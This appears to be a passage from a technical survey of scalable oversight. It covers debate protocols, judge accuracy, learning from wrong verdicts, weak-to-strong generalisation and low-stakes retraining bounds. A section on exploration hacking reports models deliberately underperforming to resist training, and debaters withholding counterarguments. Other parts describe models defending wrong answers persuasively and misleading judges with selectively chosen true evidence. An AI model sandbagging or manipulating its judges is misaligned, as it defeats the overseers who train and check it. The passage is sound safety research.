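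The natural arguments for many safety claims are unstable. For example, the claim that no component of the data centre has a security hole depends on every component being sound. To win a debate about it, Alice would need another argument with some redundancy, such as several overlapping sets of tests. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this demand is reasonable, because a conclusion that depends on many imprecise human judgements all being right deserves suspicion. But if the claim is true and nobody can find a stable argument for it, the company would have to do without the answer or accept it unchecked.

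A second AI system may not be necessary if Bob only has to draw subclaims at random. Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two equally able systems, one of which is truthful, and they replace the second system with a verifier that checks random parts of the argument. Their method works if the conclusion survives changes to a small fraction ε of the human judgements. One version needs only on the order of 1/ε judgements, regardless of depth, but it is secure only against provers limited to polynomial time. It also requires a complete description of the computation in advance, whereas Alice can develop her argument during the debate. The method can't handle unstable computations either. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that no single-prover method can handle every computation that uses a black box, because a verifier might have to check every answer the box gave.

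### How accurate are the judges?

The theorems don't predict how well real judges will do. To test this, experimenters have to give the debaters an advantage over the judge. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) distinguishes experiments by the kind of advantage. In Khan and colleagues' 2024 experiments, the debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments the same year, the debaters were larger models than the judge or had more room to reason.

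These two designs test different things. Hiding the text from the judge tests whether debate brings out the relevant evidence, since a debater can often settle a dispute by pointing to a passage that the judge would have understood immediately. Results from this design are weaker evidence about the company's problem, in which the staff may have all the documents and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

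According to Zhang and colleagues, experiments with human and AI judges, including these two, found that judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultation. In a consultation, a single adviser argues for an answer, which in these experiments was wrong half the time. Many of the human judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think that this comparison overstates the benefit of debate, because it mostly shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time. They also object to measuring success by the judge's accuracy. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one more than 90 per cent of the time. A judge who always believed the model would therefore have been equally accurate without any oversight.

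One proposal is to measure how much a model gains by telling the truth. If a judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 when the model argues for it, and gives the false answer 0.6 when the model argues for that instead, the gain is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The experiment used 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and some of the debaters had a calculator that the judge lacked. Models gained more by telling the truth under debate than under any other method tested, and debate's advantage was larger with more persuasive debaters. Consultation did worse than letting the judge answer alone. Extra rounds of debate made no significant difference, perhaps because the problems were too simple to need them. The experiment was small, and the models argued for false answers only because they were instructed to.

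Zhang and colleagues report larger tests in which the stronger model had no hidden text and faced no opposing debater. One model defended an answer, and a second, usually weaker model questioned it before accepting or rejecting the answer. The table shows how often the second model accepted the first model's initial answer unchanged. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult science questions. The 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam are harder and cover many subjects.

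| Questions | Defender and checker | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 101 of 151 (67%) | 7 of 47 (15%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 83 of 153 (54%) | 2 of 45 (4%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 24 of 96 (25%) | 134 of 417 (32%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 158 of 215 (73%) | 110 of 298 (37%) |

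On the science questions, 94 per cent of the answers Haiku accepted were right. On the harder exam, only 15 per cent of the answers it accepted were right, which is below the share of right answers overall. The correction for fallible checks from the previous section would be useless there, since the checker accepted wrong answers at least as readily as right ones. The stronger pair did much better, but about 41 per cent of the answers its checker accepted without change were still wrong. The two pairs differed in both models, so the results can't show how much of the difference came from the checker.

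Zhang and colleagues also told Sonnet to deliberately defend a wrong answer on each of the 198 science questions. Haiku accepted 12 of them. When Sonnet also had the information that its checker was a smaller model and tried to be convincing, Haiku accepted 18. The difference could easily be due to chance. A model trained for a long time to win might find better strategies than one only instructed to deceive.

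### Mistakes in carrying out a check

In the debate theorems, human judgement defines the right answer, so the judge can't be wrong about the last claim. Real judges make mistakes, and a low average error rate gives little protection because the debaters influence which claim the judge sees. Suppose a judge would wrongly reject one of the 1,024 claims at the bottom of a true argument. In the original protocol, a dishonest Bob who knew which one could steer every debate towards it.

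Zhang and colleagues make room for such mistakes in a model with one AI system and one human checker. Suppose that a correctly performed check would pass a false claim with a probability of at most q, and that the person performs it correctly with a probability of at least c. Then the check as performed passes a false claim with a probability of at most

1 − c(1 − q).

The person rejects the claim as soon as one check fails, and accepts it only once enough checks have passed to bring the product of these probabilities below a chosen limit. More checks make a false claim less likely to be accepted, but a true claim is also more likely to fail one by mistake.

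In their example, an AI system claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The schedule has to meet 100 requirements, and the organiser checks one at random in each round. A single conflict makes the claim false, so this is another unstable claim. If the organiser performs each check correctly 90 per cent of the time, a bad schedule passes a round with a probability of up to 0.991, and it takes 332 rounds to bring its chance of passing them all below 5 per cent. But the guaranteed chance that the organiser makes no mistake in 332 rounds is 0.9³³², which is practically zero. With a reliability of 99.99 per cent, the organiser would need 299 rounds and would complete them without a mistake at least 97 per cent of the time.

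Smaller checks can help if they are much easier to perform. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of checking the product of two matrices. A person can redo the whole multiplication, or use a quick randomised test that catches a wrong product at least half the time. The comparison uses assumed rather than measured reliabilities. For the same total effort, redoing the multiplication would let through up to 6.2 per cent of wrong products, while five quick tests would let through at most 3.3 per cent and still accept at least 91 per cent of correct ones. If the full multiplication took half the effort they assume, it would let through up to 3.4 per cent, and most of the quick tests' advantage would disappear.

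Nobody has measured these reliabilities with human checkers. Average accuracy in a study wouldn't establish c, because c has to hold for whatever the AI system presents. A dishonest system could present accurate information in a form that makes checkers more likely to make mistakes.

### True but selective evidence

Even if the judge reaches the right verdict, the debate may have taught them other things. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is safe. A debater who correctly argues that it is unsafe could favour, among many true pieces of evidence, those that suggest neglected maintenance. The opponent may have no way to win by objecting, since the evidence is accurate and the bridge is unsafe.

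Holland and colleagues analyse a precise version of this in the debate protocol for uncertain judgements. Alice shifts each probability she reports by a small amount Δ, up or down depending on what she wants to convey. If Δ is below 1/(2,400K), the shifts are too small for an honest Bob to challenge successfully, and her chance of winning hardly changes. The information she conveys grows in proportion to Δ² times the number of steps. For K = 1, the shifts would become clearly informative only after perhaps several million steps. Selecting whole pieces of evidence, as in the bridge example, could have an effect much sooner, but the theorem doesn't measure that.

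A partial remedy is to let Bob challenge the average of Alice's errors over many recent steps. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average, while a steady shift remains. With a long enough window, an honest Alice still wins at least 60 per cent of the time when her claim is true, and an Alice who shifts her reports by a detectable amount wins less than 1 per cent of the time. The judge must do more work to examine the window, and Alice could still use shifts too small to detect or other ways of selecting evidence.

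Their analysis is purely theoretical, and it doesn't show that selective evidence leads judges to wrong verdicts in the debate where it appears. The danger is more likely to come later. If the people who judged the bridge unsafe then have to decide who was responsible, they may already believe it was the maintenance crew, although nobody has argued the other side.

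## Learning from the judge's verdicts

The debate theorems concern debaters who already know how the judge will decide. In training, the debaters have to learn this from verdicts, and they might settle on wrong answers while doing so. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier work largely ignored this problem. They think learning should be central to the subject, because an AI system's advantage over people is more likely to come from what it has learned about the world than from solving problems that are intractable for every computer.

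### Learning without seeing the answers

Lechner and colleagues model training as online learning, in which questions arrive one at a time and the learner answers each before getting any feedback. The questions need not come from a fixed distribution, and an adversary may have chosen them. In each round, Alice answers a yes-or-no question and defends her answer against Bob. The debaters see the judge's verdict but never the true answer.

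Success is measured by how many of Alice's answers are wrong after T rounds. The judge follows a fixed rule, and the debaters know only that it belongs to a given class of rules. The true answer is the one Alice can defend under the judge's rule however Bob replies. A verdict can favour the wrong answer even if the judge applies the rule perfectly, because Alice may have missed a winning argument or Bob may have missed a winning objection.

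The first case they analyse is one where Alice and Bob cooperate to get as few answers wrong as possible. Here the best achievable result depends on a number called the debate learning dimension, d, which they define with a tree:

- Each node holds a question, and each branch from it is one thing the debaters could do, meaning an answer together with a full exchange of arguments.
- Each branch ends in a verdict, and some rule in the class must fit all the verdicts along any path.
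- The score of a path is the number of wrong answers on it, under whichever of the fitting rules makes that number largest.
- The depth of the tree is the score of the path that is best for the debaters, and d is the greatest depth of any such tree.

Lechner and colleagues prove that d is the best mistake bound that cooperating debaters with a deterministic strategy can guarantee. To achieve it, the debaters have to keep a separate tally of past mistakes for every rule still possible, because nobody tells them which answers were wrong.

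One example has a single question and 40 possible arguments. The judge either always decides "no" or decides "yes" whenever one particular argument comes up. Alice and Bob can each try one argument per round, so they need 20 rounds to try them all. If Alice alternates between answering "yes" and "no" during those rounds, she is wrong exactly ten times, and after that she knows the answer. This class of judges has dimension 10.

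### When the debaters compete

In debate, the two sides normally compete, and each usually aims to lose as few rounds as possible. Lechner and colleagues use an even smaller example to show how badly this can go. There is one question, and Alice has two possible arguments. If she uses the first, the judge gives the true answer whatever Bob says. If she uses the second, the judge gives whichever answer Bob supports.

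Alice doesn't know the true answer or the decisive argument, so she has four combinations to choose from. She picks one at random, keeps it until she loses, and then tries another. Suppose Bob always supports Alice's answer. This is strange for an opponent, but it counts as optimal if Bob is only minimising his worst-case losses. In the worst case, Alice has an unbeatable position in every round, so Bob loses all T rounds whatever strategy he uses.

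With probability 1/4, Alice starts with the wrong answer and the indecisive argument. Bob agrees with her, the judge follows Bob, and Alice never changes her mind. The expected number of wrong answers is therefore at least T/4. She can also reach this combination after losing with another, which raises the figure to about T/3. Her expected number of losses is at most 1.5 throughout, so her record in the debates doesn't reveal the wrong answers.

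The remedy is to minimise regret, which here compares each debater with one who knows the judge's rule. Alice's regret equals her losses, because with that knowledge she could win every round. Bob's regret excludes the rounds that nobody could have won against her. Bob can reduce his regret to zero by always objecting. Alice then loses with every combination except the right one, and she tries 1.5 wrong combinations on average before finding it. She therefore gives at most 1.5 wrong answers in expectation, however long training lasts.

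The general result bounds the number of Alice's mistakes by the sum of the two regrets. Let U be the number of irrefutable rounds, meaning those in which Alice gives the true answer with an argument that no reply could beat.

1. Alice makes no mistakes in irrefutable rounds, so mistakes ≤ T − U.
2. Exactly one debater loses each round, so T = Alice's losses + Bob's losses.
3. Therefore mistakes ≤ Alice's losses + (Bob's losses − U), which is the sum of their regrets.

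The bound helps only if both regrets are small, and sometimes Alice's regret can't be. In another example, one special question has an unknown answer, which the judge reveals in every debate about it. All the other questions have the known answer "no", but Alice is sure to win a debate about one of them only if she correctly guesses which of two arguments works for that question. On a series of new questions she loses half the time, so no strategy has a worst-case regret below T/2. By this measure, a strategy that guesses the special question's answer afresh each time it comes up is no worse than any other. But if only the special question comes up, that strategy gives T/2 wrong answers in expectation, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

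These examples show that the objectives permit bad learning, not that competition causes it. An Alice who remembered the verdict on the special question would have the same worst-case regret and would make at most one mistake. A Bob rewarded for actual wins during training would soon learn to object. Lechner and colleagues suggest that training with cooperating debaters deserves more attention. But cooperation in this theory assumes that both debaters aim to find the true answer, and developers turned to debate because they can't assume that about a model.

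### Wrong verdicts

Now suppose up to k of the verdicts don't follow the judge's rule, perhaps because the judge was tired or confused. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after every answer, it can tolerate such errors well. The relevant quantity is the Littlestone dimension, L, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when all the labels are correct. Equivalently, L is the length of the longest series of yes-or-no questions, each of which may depend on the earlier answers, such that every possible sequence of answers agrees with some function in the class.

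*Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) proves that when k labels are wrong, the best learner for a class of Littlestone dimension L makes at most k + O(√(kL) + L) mistakes in expectation, counted against the given labels. When k is much larger than L, this bound is only a small percentage above k, the number of errors in the labels themselves.

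Debate lacks this protection. Lechner and colleagues prove that for some classes of judges, k wrong verdicts cause on the order of k times d mistakes. In the example with 40 arguments, suppose the judge should decide "yes" when argument 17 comes up but wrongly decides "no" the first k times. The debaters can't rule out any argument until they have tried it more than k times, because the first k verdicts on it would be "no" whichever judge they face. Until then, Alice can only guess. In ordinary online learning, a wrong label misleads the learner about one answer, and the next correct label provides new evidence. In this debate, almost all the evidence comes from the verdicts on argument 17, and the first k of those are wrong.

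To see the size of the effect, take 100,000 rounds with 1,000 wrong verdicts, and let d and L both be 10.

- Ordinary online learning: setting the hidden constants to 1, the bound is 1,000 + √10,000 + 10 = 1,110 mistakes, or 1.1 per cent of answers.
- Learning from debate: in the example, every learner makes about 10,000 mistakes in expectation, or 10 per cent of answers, all within the first 40,000 rounds.

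Lechner and colleagues also give a method that limits the expected number of mistakes for any class. It runs 4k copies of the best learner, answers by majority vote, and gives each verdict to one copy chosen at random. At most k copies receive a wrong verdict. The other copies each make at most d mistakes in the rounds where they receive the verdict, so they make at most 4kd such mistakes in total. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least 2k copies are wrong, and at least k of these have received only correct verdicts. The random draw picks one of those k with probability at least a quarter, so the vote is wrong at most 16kd times in expectation. In the example, this bound is 160,000 mistakes, which guarantees nothing because there are only 100,000 rounds.

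The result depends heavily on which verdicts are wrong. If the same 1,000 errors were spread randomly among the 100,000 verdicts, the debaters could try each pair of arguments five times and go with the majority. They would almost certainly know the answer after 100 rounds and about 50 mistakes. Systematic errors, where the judge repeatedly fails to recognise the argument that matters, are more harmful.

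Errors can prevent learning even when they don't depend on what the debaters do. In a further example, the judge follows the same rule for every question, except that one of the four possible pairs of arguments, a different one each time, misleads the judge. Debaters who choose their arguments at random get a true verdict three times in four. By following the majority of past verdicts, they make fewer than nine mistakes in expectation, however many questions they face. But if a random third of the verdicts favour the false answer whatever the arguments, the share of true verdicts falls to 2/3 × 3/4, or half. The verdicts then contain no information, and any learner is wrong half the time.

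### From a mistake bound to an error rate

A mistake bound concerns questions that the debaters have already answered. If the questions are i.i.d. and the learner makes at most M mistakes in expectation over T rounds, a standard argument called online-to-batch conversion turns this bound into an average-case guarantee for new questions.

1. Let hₜ be the model as it stands just before round t. It depends only on the first t − 1 rounds.
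2. The question in round t is independent of those rounds, so the probability that hₜ gets it wrong is hₜ's true error rate.
3. Adding over all rounds, the expected total of the T error rates equals the expected number of mistakes, which is at most M.
4. If the company picks one of the T models at random, its expected error rate is therefore at most M/T.

This works even if nobody sees a true answer, because M limits the mistakes whether or not anyone notices them. With d = 10 and no wrong verdicts, 1,000 debates are enough for an expected error rate of 1 per cent, and 100,000 are enough for 0.01 per cent.

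More training doesn't necessarily help when some verdicts are wrong, because k grows with T. If a share w of the verdicts is wrong, the bound is 16wd, however long training lasts. Guaranteeing an expected error rate of 1 per cent with d = 10 requires w to be at most one in 16,000. A better learning method might relax this requirement, but in the hardest classes w would still have to be below about one in 1,000. In the review of test conversations described earlier, two people disagreed on one in ten.

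The guarantee applies to a model chosen at random from those produced during training, but a company would normally use the final one. It could score the final model on a held-out set to get a bound without knowing d. A mistake bound, by contrast, would let the company work out before training how many verdicts it needs and how reliable they have to be.

The theory can't yet provide a guarantee for a real model. It covers only yes-or-no answers and a finite list of possible arguments, and the debaters have to know a class of rules that includes the judge's. If the class is too broad, the theory guarantees nothing. For example, if the class includes every possible judge, the earlier verdicts don't help predict the next one, and d is infinite. The theory also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and the optimal strategy has to consider every way the remaining debates could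 go. Nobody has estimated d for human judges.

### Students that outdo their teachers

Research on weak-to-strong generalisation is more encouraging about faulty supervision. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong model (the student) learns from the labels of a weaker model (the teacher) and becomes more accurate than the teacher. Burns and colleagues found that GPT-4 trained on GPT-2's labels did better than GPT-2 on a variety of tasks, but not as well as GPT-4 trained on true labels.

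*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains this using neighbouring inputs, such as paraphrases of the same text. If the teacher mislabels a text but labels most of its paraphrases correctly, a student that tends to give paraphrases the same answer would have to disagree with many of the correct labels to copy the mistake. The student therefore fits the teacher's labels better by correcting the mistake.

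They tested this on film reviews with a crude teacher, a rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible" and negative if it appears less often. On negative reviews that the rule could label, it was wrong 11 per cent of the time, while the student was wrong at most 4 per cent of the time over five training runs. On positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33 per cent of the time and the student did no better, with an error rate of up to 35 per cent. Both results are consistent with the theory. Correctly labelled positive reviews had fewer mislabelled neighbours than correctly labelled negative ones, and the calculated error bounds were 5 per cent for negative reviews and 37 per cent for positive ones.

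A second explanation, from Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measures the student's gain by its misfit, the amount by which it still disagrees with the teacher after training. For numerical predictions and squared error, they prove that

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit.

The proof is geometric. Treat each function as a point, with the average squared difference between two functions as the squared distance between them.

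1. The student can represent a certain set of functions. Assume that the set is convex, meaning that a mixture of any two functions in it is also in it, and that it contains the truth.
2. Training picks the function in the set that is closest to the teacher.
3. The lines from this function to the teacher and to the truth form an angle of at least 90 degrees. Otherwise the student could get closer to the teacher by moving towards the truth.
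4. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth is at least the sum of the squared distances from teacher to student and from student to truth.

If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. A student that can reproduce the teacher's labels exactly has no misfit, so the theorem does not guarantee any gain. The convexity assumption holds when developers retrain only the last layer of a network, but not in general when they retrain all of it. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification.

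Later work suggests that stopping training early can keep the student from copying the teacher. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, find that when data is plentiful, a small network corrects its teacher's labels early in training but can get worse again if training continues. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study networks where only the output layer learns. They calculate that stopping at the right time can reduce the student's error to about the square of the teacher's, but no further, so an error of 0.01 becomes roughly 0.0001. Without early stopping, the student ends up reproducing the teacher. Their formulas rely on an approximation that is supported by simulations but not proven for these networks. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*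 (2026), a shortage of labelled inputs can also prevent an exact copy, even when the student has the same capacity as the teacher.

The kind of mistakes the teacher makes also matters. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) shows, for a similar simple model, that a student can always improve on a teacher whose error is mostly variance, the part that would change with a different training sample. The student can also reduce a consistent bias, but only under further conditions. *Trust Functions* (2026) summarises recent theory as finding that students inherit a teacher's systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data lets them correct those mistakes.

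A change in the inputs can also remove the student's gain over the teacher. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) considers data with a majority and a minority group, such as photos of cows in pastures and photos of cows elsewhere. If the minority group makes up the same share of the teacher's training data as of the inputs the teacher labels for the student, the student always does better than the teacher once it has enough labels. If the shares differ, the student may fail to improve even with unlimited labels. Liu and colleagues got consistent improvements by retraining the student on the examples where it was most confident. The same kind of mismatch would arise if staff had mostly judged answers about the old hardware and then labelled a batch mostly about the new.

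Lechner and colleagues reach a more pessimistic result because they assume much less. Their bounds must hold for the worst sequence of questions and the worst choice of wrong verdicts, whereas weak-to-strong theory averages over a distribution and keeps the teacher fixed. The student in that theory gets labels that are direct, if imperfect, evidence about the answers, while a verdict may give no information unless the right argument has come up. The student also benefits from structure in the problem, such as correct labels near the wrong ones or a set of functions that includes the truth but not the teacher's mistakes. In the debate examples, no such structure helps the learner recognise a wrong verdict.

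A language model trained by debate probably falls in between. It knows a lot before this training starts, which could help it resist some of the judge's mistakes. But unlike a teacher's labels, which stay the same whatever the student does, the judge's verdicts depend on the debater's arguments. If an argument regularly misleads the judge, training reinforces it, so the judge will see it more often.

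### A plateau may not be an equilibrium

The guarantees for debate also require the debaters to play close to their best. The first of the four claims in Buhl and colleagues' safety case is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much by changing its strategy. Developers can see when rewards stop rising, but they can't conclude from this that no better strategy exists.

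When two copies of one model debate each other on equal terms, their average win rate stays at 50 per cent throughout training. Rewards that vary are more informative, but in prover-estimator debate, which has such rewards, the margin for error is so small that a gap of that size would be hard to see on a training curve.

The strategies may also cycle. Lechner and colleagues mention two earlier papers that treat debate as a repeated game and give efficient methods for keeping both sides' regret low. By a classic result, the average of the strategies played over time then approaches an equilibrium, but the latest strategy, which is usually the one a company deploys, may not. For example, two players of rock, paper, scissors could each play rock, then paper, then scissors for equal stretches. Their average would be the equilibrium of one third each, but an opponent who knew their current choice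 could always beat it.

The most basic obstacle is that reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model tries. One common method, GRPO, generates a group of responses to each question and favours those with above-average rewards. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, point out that if the responses are all the same, so are their rewards, and the model learns nothing from them. If a debater would use a certain winning counterargument once in a million attempts, it has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in 100,000 attempts, and the training curve may level off without it.

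This can happen by accident, but a model might also do it on purpose. In exploration hacking, a model changes what it tries during training to influence the result. In a debate, it could avoid making certain counterarguments to keep people from learning about them. If both debaters are copies of the same model, both may avoid them, and neither would lose rounds as a result.

Jang and colleagues provide the first experimental evidence that such resistance can work. They trained models to underperform deliberately on certain tasks and then used reinforcement learning to try to recover the hidden abilities. Some of the models resisted this while still doing well on related tasks. Reinforcement learning mostly recovered the abilities in an earlier experiment by other researchers, where the models had learned to imitate a weaker model instead of following a strategy.

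The experimenters had trained the resistant models to resist, so these models don't show that a model would start resisting by itself. Jang and colleagues looked for signs of this in the frontier models of early 2026. Some reasoned explicitly about holding back when they had enough information about their training, and they reasoned this way more often when they came across the information indirectly. They refrained from exploration hacking mainly because they weren't inclined to act on such reasoning, rather than because they couldn't reason strategically. None of the experiments involved debate.

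The countermeasures had some success. Monitoring the models' reasoning or actions could reveal the resistance, as could adding random noise to their weights. Training on examples of good performance quickly restored the hidden abilities. This training would be hard to apply to debates about questions beyond human ability, because someone would have to supply examples of the counterarguments the model was withholding.

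Buhl and colleagues want an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up substantial rewards. Developers then wouldn't need to define or detect scheming, only to show that the model couldn't have found a much better strategy. They don't know how to get such a guarantee, and they expect it to require new methods for examining the model's internals. They suggest taking many samples from a trusted model, keeping the best, and using the result to estimate how much reward a more capable model should have been able to find. Another suggestion is to hold Alice fixed and continue training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she had been playing near her best. But if Bob started as a copy of Alice, he might be avoiding the same counterarguments as she is, which would also keep her reward high.

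## Retraining when the inputs change

Training may bring both debaters close to their best play on the training questions, but the staff will soon be asking about new hardware. The company can respond by continuing to train the model, judging its answers to the new questions as it judged the old ones and updating it on the verdicts. The model may do badly for a while after each change. If no single mistake matters much, the main concern is the total damage it does before it catches up.

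### The low-stakes target

Christiano made this precise in 2021. His target, which Buhl and colleagues adopt, uses three quantities:

- ρ is the most harm that any single decision can do.
- k is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. The model makes decision t + k after training on everything up to decision t.
- T is the total number of decisions.

The target is a total loss of at most O(ρk√T), compared with a model that is aligned throughout. The O notation omits a constant factor.

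The formula doesn't depend on the distribution of inputs, so they can change at any time and in any way, and an adversary may even choose them. However, the bound covers only the total loss. Since the loss can never exceed ρT, the target adds no constraint until T passes k², which is 10,000 decisions if k is 100. With the same k, the target allows a loss of 100,000ρ after a million decisions, or 10 per cent of the maximum. As T grows, the average loss allowed per decision shrinks but the total rises, so the target is useful only if ρk is small compared with everything at stake.

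The harm in ρ includes long-term consequences. If one decision could let the model switch off its own retraining, ρ would include all the harm that followed, and the setting would not be low-stakes.

### Adding up the losses

Christiano shows that the total loss is a sum of separate losses, even though the model's mistakes can change the situations it meets later. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected value of the whole sequence if the model outputs y at step t and an aligned model makes every later decision. Let yₜ be the model's actual output at step t, and y*ₜ what an aligned model would output in the same situation.

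1. With aligned decisions throughout, the expected value is U₁(y*₁). With the model's real decisions, it is U_T(y_T).
2. Uₜ₊₁(y*ₜ₊₁) equals Uₜ(yₜ) on average, because both describe the model's real decisions up to step t, followed by aligned ones.
3. Add up the differences Uₜ(y*ₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ) over all T steps. By step 2, the second part of each difference cancels the first part of the next.
4. Only U₁(y*₁) − U_T(y_T) remains, which is the total loss.

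Each difference concerns a situation that the model has reached. A learner that does nearly as well as the aligned model in those situations therefore has a small total loss, and nobody has to predict the situations.

Earlier work on imitation shows what can happen without retraining. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) reviews results for a model that learns to copy a person's actions. Suppose the model errs at rate ε in the situations that the person's own actions lead to. Its first mistake may take it somewhere unfamiliar, where all its later actions may be wrong too. The upper limit on mistakes in a run of T actions is then T²ε. For 2,000 actions and an ε of 0.1 per cent, the limit is 4,000 mistakes, which is more than the number of actions. In 2010 Ross and Bagnell found a training method that reduces the limit to Tε, or two mistakes in this example,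 if the model can approximately recover from its errors. These results assume that the environment restarts after each run, as the sealed data centre does.

### Where the square root comes from

The √T comes from a standard proof about gradient descent, which trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their parameters to reduce the loss. Let wₜ be the parameters at step t, gₜ the gradient of the loss, η the step size and w* any fixed parameters to compare with.

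1. Each update subtracts ηgₜ from wₜ. This changes the squared distance to w* by −2η gₜ·(wₜ − w*) + η²|gₜ|².
2. If the loss is convex, meaning that its graph never dips below a tangent, the extra loss of wₜ compared with w* is at most gₜ·(wₜ − w*).
3. The squared distance starts at no more than some D² and cannot fall below zero. If no gradient is longer than G, adding up the steps limits the total extra loss to D²/2η + ηTG²/2.
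4. Choosing η = D/(G√T) makes this DG√T.

The proof assumes that feedback arrives before the next decision. If feedback is delayed by k decisions, the company could rotate k copies of the model, so that each copy makes every kth decision and gets its feedback before its next one. Each copy's extra loss is then of the order of √(T/k), so the total across the k copies is of the order of √(kT). Christiano's target of k√T is therefore looser than necessary for convex losses.

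Neural networks don't have convex losses. Step 2 fails, and training can settle on parameters that no small change improves, although much better ones exist elsewhere. Christiano acknowledged this gap and gave several reasons for expecting a similar bound to hold anyway:

- If gradient descent can't find the best parameters, this handicaps aligned and unaligned models alike. The fair comparison is with the best model that training can find.
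- Any satisfactory alignment method already has to explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. That is most of what the bound requires.
- The experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with the theory.

The argument depends mostly on the second reason, which is a condition on future methods rather than evidence about existing ones. The proof also compares the model with a single fixed w*, but the aligned model should improve as the real one does. Christiano thought similar methods could handle a w* that changes over time.

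There has been little progress on the gap since. Buhl and colleagues, writing four years later, cite only weak evidence that training finds the equilibrium they need. Efficient methods exist for small games whose strategies fit in a table, but debate between language models is not such a game. They are significantly uncertain whether gradient descent would find the equilibrium in a realistic time, and they don't measure how fast a debating model recovers when its questions change.

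### What retraining leaves open

A regret bound limits the total number of mistakes a model makes, but not when it makes them. If the bound allows 1,000 more mistakes, the model could get the next 1,000 questions wrong without violating it. A long record of correct answers therefore doesn't guarantee that the next one will be correct. Christiano accepted this. He wanted a guarantee only about average performance over the whole sequence, and he agreed that a later shift in the inputs might require more human feedback. That could be a problem if the model works much faster than people can judge its answers.

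Retraining also means that the training signal has to generalise instead of the model. The model no longer has to extend its old patterns to the new hardware, but the judges have to be right about it. If they are wrong, retraining teaches the model their mistakes. In Christiano's ideal version, the signal is the exact value Uₜ, which nobody can compute because some consequences take years to appear. The realistic aim is to do as well as an aligned model, as judged by the best estimate of Uₜ available at the time.

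Low-stakes settings can still be dangerous. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. An AI system could do great damage there if people couldn't understand the steps.

### The debate safety case

Buhl and colleagues give the fullest account of how retraining could be part of an argument for deploying a system. Their sketch is a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe in a particular setting. It makes four claims:

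1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the model errs on at most a share ε′ of questions.
3. Retraining during deployment keeps the error rate below a somewhat higher limit, ε.
4. Errors at rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

Exploration hacking is the main threat to the first claim. The case for the second claim compares debate with an imaginary computation that would write out every possible argument and counterargument and put each line of argument to a judge. Debate must give nearly the same answers as this computation, and obfuscated arguments and stability both affect whether it does. The computation must also be right on most questions, and it might not be. A debater could use a word in one sense in one subclaim and in another sense elsewhere, and judges who see only the ends of arguments wouldn't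 notice. Some truths may also be hard to defend by explicit argument, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which experiment is worth running.

To support the third claim, the company holds a debate about every action the model takes during deployment, for example on whether it is the right next step. It retrains the model every k steps, using the same rewards as before. The company also trains a version of the model to assess the finished paper, holds n debates about the paper, and uses the paper only if it passes all of them. If each debate independently had a 10 per cent chance of missing a flaw, five debates would all miss it one time in 100,000. But the debates all rely on the same kind of judge, so a flaw that such judges can't recognise would pass all five.

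### From ε′ to ε

Even a perfectly up-to-date model would still make the errors that the training signal fails to correct. Buhl and colleagues therefore suggest a total loss of

O(ρk√T + ρε′T).

The first term accounts for catching up with changes, and the second accounts for the remaining errors. Dividing by ρT and ignoring constants gives a limit on the average error rate, ε ≈ k/√T + ε′. The table uses k = 100 and ε′ = 0.1 per cent.

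| Decisions (T) | Catching up (k/√T) | Remaining errors (ε′) | Limit on the average (ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% | 0.1% | no limit |
| 1 million | 10% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| 100 million | 1% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 1 trillion | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.11% |

The loss from catching up dominates until about 10 billion decisions, or five million runs if one run in the data centre takes 2,000 actions. The crossover comes at k²/ε′² decisions, so shortening the delay k from 100 to 10 would bring it down to 100 million. The sharper bound for convex losses, √(kT), would do the same with k still at 100. A real system may adapt much faster than any of these bounds, but then the evidence for ε would have to come from measuring it, for example with random checks.

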